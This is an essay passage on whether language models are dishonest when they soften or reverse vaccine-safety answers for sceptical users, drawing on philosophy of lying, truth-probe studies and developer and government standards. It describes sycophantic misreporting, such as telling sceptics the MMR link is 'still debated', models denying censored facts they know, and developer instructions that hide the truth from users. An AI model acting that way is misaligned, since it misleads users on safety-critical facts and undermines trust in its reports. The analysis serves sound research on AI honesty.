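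The same method could easily be applied to politically charged factual claims, but the results would mean something different. A model that declines to take sides on student debt makes no factual error. But if a model declined to say whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, yet firmly and consistently chose "no" when forced to answer, it would be withholding an answer that the evidence supports. Something like this already happens with political facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that some Chinese open models usually deny or evade facts about censored subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally state them correctly, which indicates that they hold the knowledge.

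## When a gap counts as dishonest

A model that holds the facts about Tiananmen and denies them seems to be lying. It is harder to say that of a model that tells one parent the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism and tells another that scientists still debate it. An audience gap shows only that the model's answer fell further than its internal truth score did. People who call this dishonest may mean any of several faults, and evidence of one may not be evidence of another.

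### Lying, misleading, withholding and bullshit

Philosophers usually define lying as saying something you believe to be false with the intention that the listener believe it. A salesman who privately thinks the MMR vaccine causes autism lies if he tells a parent that it doesn't, even though his statement is true. A parent who sincerely repeats the myth isn't lying. Some philosophers drop the intention to deceive from the definition because of cases like a student who denies cheating to a dean who plainly knows about it. The student can't hope to convince the dean but still seems to be lying.

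Speakers can also mislead with true statements alone. "Many parents first notice signs of autism soon after the MMR vaccination" is true, because children get their first dose at about the age when those signs tend to appear. A worried parent who hears it without that explanation will probably blame the vaccine. Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading is in general no better than lying, though many people think it is.

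Withholding is open when the listener knows that something has been left out, as with "I'd rather not comment." A reply that rejects the link between vaccines and autism but doesn't mention that the original study was retracted for fraud is covert withholding, at least if the omission affects what the listener concludes.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt added a further category in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, only what effect it has. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that this category describes chatbots better than "lying" or "hallucinating" does.

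*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turns Frankfurt's idea into a number:

bullshit index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability a model gives each claim internally and whether the model asserts that claim. Suppose a model gives two true claims a probability of 0.9 and two false ones 0.1. If it asserts only the true claims, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts only the false ones, r is −1 and the index is still 0, because a perfect liar's statements depend on the truth as closely as an honest speaker's do. If it asserts whatever the user believes, and the user believes one of the true claims and one of the false ones, r is 0 and the index is 1.

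This measure classes a thoroughly sycophantic model as a bullshitter, not a liar. But if the user is wrong about all four claims, the same model asserts only falsehoods and looks like a perfect liar. A tester who used only vaccine sceptics and vaccine myths could easily mistake sycophancy for lying in this way. To avoid this, the test has to include users who are right about some things and wrong about others.

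### Belief, voice and aim

Anyone who calls a model dishonest has to show that the model has a belief, that it asserts something in its own voice, and that its reply has the aim or function of misleading.

Truth probes and behavioural estimates address the belief condition. An internal truth score that stays high for every audience is a reasonable candidate for a belief, and a stronger one if it meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for a belief-like state. If the model has no stable estimate of whether the claim is true, its reply can't misreport one.

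It matters whether a model is speaking in its own voice, because people often say false things without vouching for them, such as when they quote someone, act, read aloud or argue a side in a debate. A model that writes a vaccine sceptic's speech at a student's request hasn't told the student anything false about vaccines.

Aim is the hardest condition to test. Nobody has a reliable way to read intentions from a model's activations, and some people doubt that models have intentions. Biologists get around a similar difficulty by talking about function. Many hoverflies have yellow and black stripes like a wasp's, and birds avoid them. Hoverflies don't intend to deceive birds, but the stripes persist because they mislead birds, so that is their function.

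Preference training could give a reply this kind of function, depending on why raters chose it. A rater who already distrusts vaccines may prefer "still debated" because it matches their existing false belief. A rater with no view may prefer the same reply because it sounds fair-minded, but would have rated it lower if they had known the evidence. In that second case, the reward depended on misleading the rater. Developers could tell the two cases apart by showing some raters the evidence before they compare replies. If those raters no longer prefer the evasive reply, the preference depended on raters not knowing the evidence.

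### Whether models assert anything

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence may be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The standard explanation is that people who assert something represent themselves as believing it, so the second half of the sentence contradicts what the first half implied.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models recognise this link. They took 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and completed each in three ways: "but that's okay" (coherent), "but I don't believe that" (Moorean) and "but it isn't" (contradictory). They told eleven open models and Claude Haiku 5.5 that someone had sincerely made the statement, and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the coherent version most often, then the Moorean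 one, then the contradictory one, which is the same order in which people rank them.

The models also mostly distinguished a speaker who vouches for a sentence from one who reads it out. In another version, Robin read "The side gate is closed" from a school worksheet and added "but I don't believe that" as her own comment. Acceptance of the Moorean sentence rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't. Acceptance of the coherent sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

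Zheng and colleagues then asked what the models think assertion requires. They used a framework in which a speaker picks the most informative sentence that the rules allow:

chance of saying u in situation s ∝ A(s, u) / N(u)

N(u) is the number of situations in which the sentence u is literally true, so sentences that are true in fewer situations are more informative. A(s, u) is 1 if the rules allow Robin to say u in situation s, and 0 if they don't. Two candidate rules disagree about one of these four situations:

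| Weather | Robin's evidence | Robin's belief | What Robin does | Moorean sentence allowed if assertion requires evidence | Allowed if assertion requires belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rain | Rain | Asserts | No | No |
| Rain | None | None | Asserts | No | No |
| Rain | Rain | No rain | Asserts | Yes | No |
| No rain | No rain | No rain | Reads "It is raining" aloud | Yes | Yes |

"It is raining" is true in three of the situations, and the Moorean sentence is true in two. When Robin reads aloud, the rules allow both sentences, so their weights are 1/3 and 1/2. The formula then gives "It is raining" a probability of 40% and the Moorean sentence a probability of 60%.

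The researchers expanded the list to 12 situations and had each model rate what Robin would be likely to say in each. The belief rule best fitted the ratings from the Qwen, Gemma and Claude models. Both rules fitted the K2 models' ratings about equally well when those models used reasoning. In one case, Robin has engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but doesn't believe it. Nearly every model allowed her to assert, on belief alone, that the walkway is unsafe.

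This disagreement between rules matters when a sceptic, without giving any new evidence about vaccines, has led the model to represent a vaccine claim as doubtful. The model's denial of the claim is then proper if assertion requires only belief, but improper if assertion requires evidence.

The models didn't apply their own rule consistently. When Zheng and colleagues reversed the question and asked which situations Robin might be in when she utters the Moorean sentence, the models often picked situations where they had ruled the sentence out. Depending on the model family, this happened in 2 to 34% of the ruled-out situations without reasoning and 27 to 58% with it. The Qwen models and Claude named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and were not reasoning about the speaker. A model's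 opinion on whether a reply would be a lie is therefore weak evidence of how it chooses its own replies.

All of this concerns models' judgments about what Robin may assert. Philosophers still disagree about whether a model can assert anything itself. Reto Gubelmann (2024) argues that language models can't yet perform speech acts because they aren't the right kind of agent. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne (2026) treat chatbots' statements as borderline assertions, somewhat like those of young children who are still learning to assert. A company may also assert things through its model, as a bank does through a recorded message. In that case, a misleading reply about vaccines could still be dishonest, but the company would be to blame.

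### The case for calling it dishonest

Suppose a model's internal truth score for the MMR claim is 0.90 with every audience, but its answer supports the claim less when the user is a sceptic, and the causal tests all indicate override. The model then has the right answer and uses it with other people, but gives this person a different one because of who they are. We would call a doctor who did this dishonest, even without measuring their brain activity.

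Critics can reply that a truth score isn't a belief, or that the model doesn't intend to mislead. The private-grader test supports the second reply, since hiding the answer from the user made little difference. But that reply is weaker if the gap is called dishonest because of its function. A habit trained by rewarding pleasing answers might operate whoever is reading, just as a hoverfly has its stripes even when no birds are around.

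### Updating on what the user says

On the opposing view, the model has learned something from the conversation. The prompt is its only source of new information, and people in a prompt are often right about things the model didn't learn in training. A model that lowers its estimate and reports the lower one is being honest.

The argument works well for a question such as whether a local clinic has run out of vaccine, but for a settled finding the update is implausibly large. A drop from 99.9% to 60% confidence takes the odds from 999:1 to 1.5:1. For that to be rational, the sceptic's remark would have to be 666 times as likely if the claim were false as if it were true. Many people would say they have read a lot about vaccines and distrust them even if the vaccine were safe, so the remark can't be nearly that informative.

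A model that updates badly is gullible rather than dishonest, though, so the defence works against the charge of dishonesty whenever the model's internal score has fallen along with its answer. It doesn't work if the score stayed at 0.90.

### Speaking in a role

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, recommend thinking of a chatbot as something that plays characters. On this view, the assistant is itself a character, which developers created through training. If that character avoids quarrels, its hedge on vaccines is part of the role, and a high truth score in the activations doesn't contradict it, just as an actor's knowledge that a dagger is rubber doesn't contradict his lines. The role-play results give this view some support, because Llama could speak as Darwin while its internal scores hardly moved.

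Actors don't deceive their audience, because the audience knows it is watching a play. In the worksheet experiment, the models accepted Robin's odd sentence because the prompt told them she was reading. A parent who asks a chatbot about a vaccine hasn't been told anything similar. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, makes a similar distinction (OpenAI, 2025). It allows a model to invent government statistics for a satirical article because the user who asked for them doesn't expect the truth.

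A role that the user doesn't know about is therefore a poor excuse, though it may shift the blame. If a company that sells supplements instructs a model to call vaccine safety an open question, it is the company that intends to mislead.

### Truthfulness instead of honesty

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose avoiding the argument about belief and intention by holding AI systems to truthfulness rather than honesty. They define honesty as stating only what one believes, so an honest system can still be badly wrong, and truthfulness as not stating falsehoods. In particular, they suggest that systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

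This standard is very practical because anyone with a transcript and a good answer key can apply it, even to closed models. It also covers models that mislead consistently, which behavioural tests of belief can't detect. A developer couldn't escape responsibility by training a model to believe something convenient.

The truthfulness standard also has drawbacks. Somebody has to decide what is true, and Evans and colleagues recognise the danger that governments or companies could use truthfulness rules to enforce their own views. The changes to the CDC's vaccine page show how quickly an official source can become unreliable for judging answers. The standard also does little to prevent misleading selections of true statements unless it is widened. Evans and colleagues suggest, among other things, asking a truthful system follow-up questions. If it had picked facts to suit a sceptic, for example,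 it would have to answer yes when asked whether the user would change their mind after a day of independent research.

Truthfulness and honesty are different properties, and it seems a mistake to assess only one. A regulator who wants accurate vaccine information needs to know whether the model is truthful, but a developer who has to repair the model also wants to know whether it already represented the accurate answer.

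### Six replies

The replies below all go to a user who says the MMR vaccine causes autism. In the first five, the model's internal truth score is as high as it is for a neutral user, and the score is assumed to count as a belief.

| Reply | Does it report the model's own state? | Could updating excuse it? | Could a role excuse it? | Is it truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the vaccine causes autism." | No | No | Only if the user knows about the role | No |
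| "Scientists still debate it." | No | No | Only if the user knows about the role | No |
| "I can see why you're worried. It doesn't cause autism." | Yes | No excuse needed | No excuse needed | Yes |
| True facts that make the link look likely | Each fact yes, the impression no | No | If the user asked for one side | Sentence by sentence |
| "I'd rather not give an opinion." | It doesn't report it | No excuse needed | No excuse needed | Yes |
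| A denial of the science after the internal score has fallen | Yes | Yes, though the updating may be irrational | No excuse needed | No |

The denial is the clearest candidate for a lie, although on the traditional definition it must also have the aim or function of misleading. "Scientists still debate it" is nearly as bad. If it didn't specify scientists, it could pass as a true statement about the public debate. It would then be misleading rather than a lie, though that makes little difference to a parent deciding about a vaccination.

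Softening the tone is honest as long as the finding still sounds just as probable. A doctor doesn't have to use the same words with a frightened parent and a medical student to be honest with both.

The choice of facts is the hardest of the six, because good communicators routinely choose facts to suit their audience. A parent worried about mercury should hear that the MMR vaccine never contained the mercury-based preservative thiomersal, and a parent worried about the retracted study should hear about the fraud. Both selections lead to the same conclusion. The panel of readers can also check whether a selection misleads. The model has adapted its explanation if both replies make the link sound equally unlikely, but it has misled the sceptic if the reply to the sceptic makes the link sound much more likely, even if every sentence is accurate.

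Declining to give an opinion is fine when the question calls for one, such as whether schools should require the vaccine. Openly declining is also better than the undisclosed positions that Pradhan and colleagues found in models' advice. But whether the vaccine causes autism is a question of fact, and declining to give an opinion on it suggests to the user that it's a matter of opinion. The refusal is more suspicious if the model gives it only to sceptics.

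The last reply is honest in the sense that the model's words match its current state. The model is like a person who sincerely agrees with whoever spoke last, whom we'd call unreliable before we called them a liar. Two parents who compared their transcripts would still be right to feel badly treated. A developer who measured the shift and released the model without fixing it would be more at fault than the model, because the developer would know that some users were getting false answers.

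### What OpenAI requires

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says models need to use judgment where their instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The guidance now follows five values, including honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A reply that sounds less certain than the model is would fall short of this value even if it contained no false sentence.

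The revision also addresses audience cues. The model, which the document now calls GPT, should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but according to Newsroom America, GPT shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks they want to hear. For example, a user who mentions being "a conservative father of two" hasn't asked for a conservative answer on vaccines. GPT can still use a softer tone, because OpenAI now wants its style to adapt to what people prefer.

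Memory could make the rule harder to follow. The revision has a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of a user's preferences. A model has to use a user's long history of distrust towards vaccines to choose its tone and examples without letting it affect the finding it reports, which looks like a difficult case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

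The October 2025 version was more specific about contested subjects. On factual questions, the model was to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as euthanasia, it was generally to give context without taking a stance, but it was to say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Where there was no valid opposing view, it was to avoid "false neutrality or excessive qualifications". The factual parts of its answer weren't to change with the user's phrasing, although it could empathise with the user's reasons. OpenAI also counted it as a lie of omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding.

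Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The red-line principles, which are OpenAI's broadest commitments, haven't changed. In one of them, OpenAI promises people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its products, and vaccine safety seems to qualify. Between the two versions, in August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A sceptic's question about how vaccines cause autism contains such a premise.

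OpenAI's 2025 text ranked possible answers from best to worst as confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. This ranking makes sense for a model that is unsure, but it is awkward to apply to the six replies. A reply that makes the MMR vaccine sound only 60% likely to be safe is arguably "hedged and right", so it ranks above an open refusal. But if the model internally represents the vaccine's safety as settled, the refusal is more honest, because the user at least knows that an answer is missing.

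ChatGPT does not reliably behave this way. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

### What Anthropic and the US government require

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a stricter rule on deception than OpenAI's. Under that rule, Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive, even with white lies. The rule also covers false impressions that Claude creates with technically true statements or selective framing, so it applies to choosing facts to suit the audience. Claude may choose what to emphasize out of compassion but should generally avoid being deliberately vague, though openly declining to answer doesn't count as vague. These norms apply only to sincere assertions, so Claude can still role-play or write persuasive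 essays when a user asks.

Anthropic wants Claude to present the main views fairly on divisive political questions and, by default, not to volunteer its own. Anthropic also says that this reticence does not justify false balance, and that Claude should state clear evidence plainly even when some people won't welcome it.

The US government's standard for language models that federal agencies buy comes from an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. That December, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the order's principles into their contracts. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality"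 principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

| | Settled science | Political opinions | What may vary with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Objective by default | A perspective only on explicit request | Style |
| Anthropic | Plain statement where the evidence is clear, no false balance | Fair account of the main views, own view not volunteered | Emphasis and framing, if they don't mislead |
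| US order | Truthful and scientific, with uncertainty where reliable sources conflict | Neutral and nonpartisan | Partisan judgments that the user prompts |

All three standards forbid telling a sceptic that the MMR vaccine causes autism while telling others that it doesn't. They differ most over instructions the user can't see. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a developer tells the model to argue as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model obeys although the user may not know about the instruction. In another, a bot called Fred claims to be unsure whether it runs on GPT-4, because its developer wants that kept secret. OpenAI marked both replies as compliant but warned that developers who use its models to mislead people may break its usage policies. Anthropic would let Claude decline to reveal which model a product uses, but not deny being Claude. The federal order would count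 a hidden partisan slant against the vendor.

The 2025 Model Spec is the most permissive of the three toward the supplement company that wants vaccine safety presented as an open question, because a developer's explicit instructions could override its default against lying. Anthropic doesn't let businesses turn Claude against the basic interests of the users it is talking to, but Anthropic's models don't always meet its standard. Mythos 5.1, for example, lapsed under pressure.

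The standards also leave open who decides what is settled. Anthropic asks Claude to base its confidence on the evidence even when official bodies disagree, while the federal order doesn't assign the decision to anyone. A health agency could buy a model that says without qualification that vaccines don't cause autism, while the CDC's website calls that claim not evidence-based. The vendor could defend the answer as scientific, and an official could object that it fails to acknowledge contradictory information. Whether the vendor had breached the contract would depend on whether the CDC's page counts as reliable.

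An agency investigating such a model might not get its weights, because the order tells the budget office to avoid demanding them where practicable and to let vendors use documents such as system prompts and evaluations to show compliance. The agency could still detect when the model gives different users contradictory answers, but it couldn't run a truth probe without the weights.
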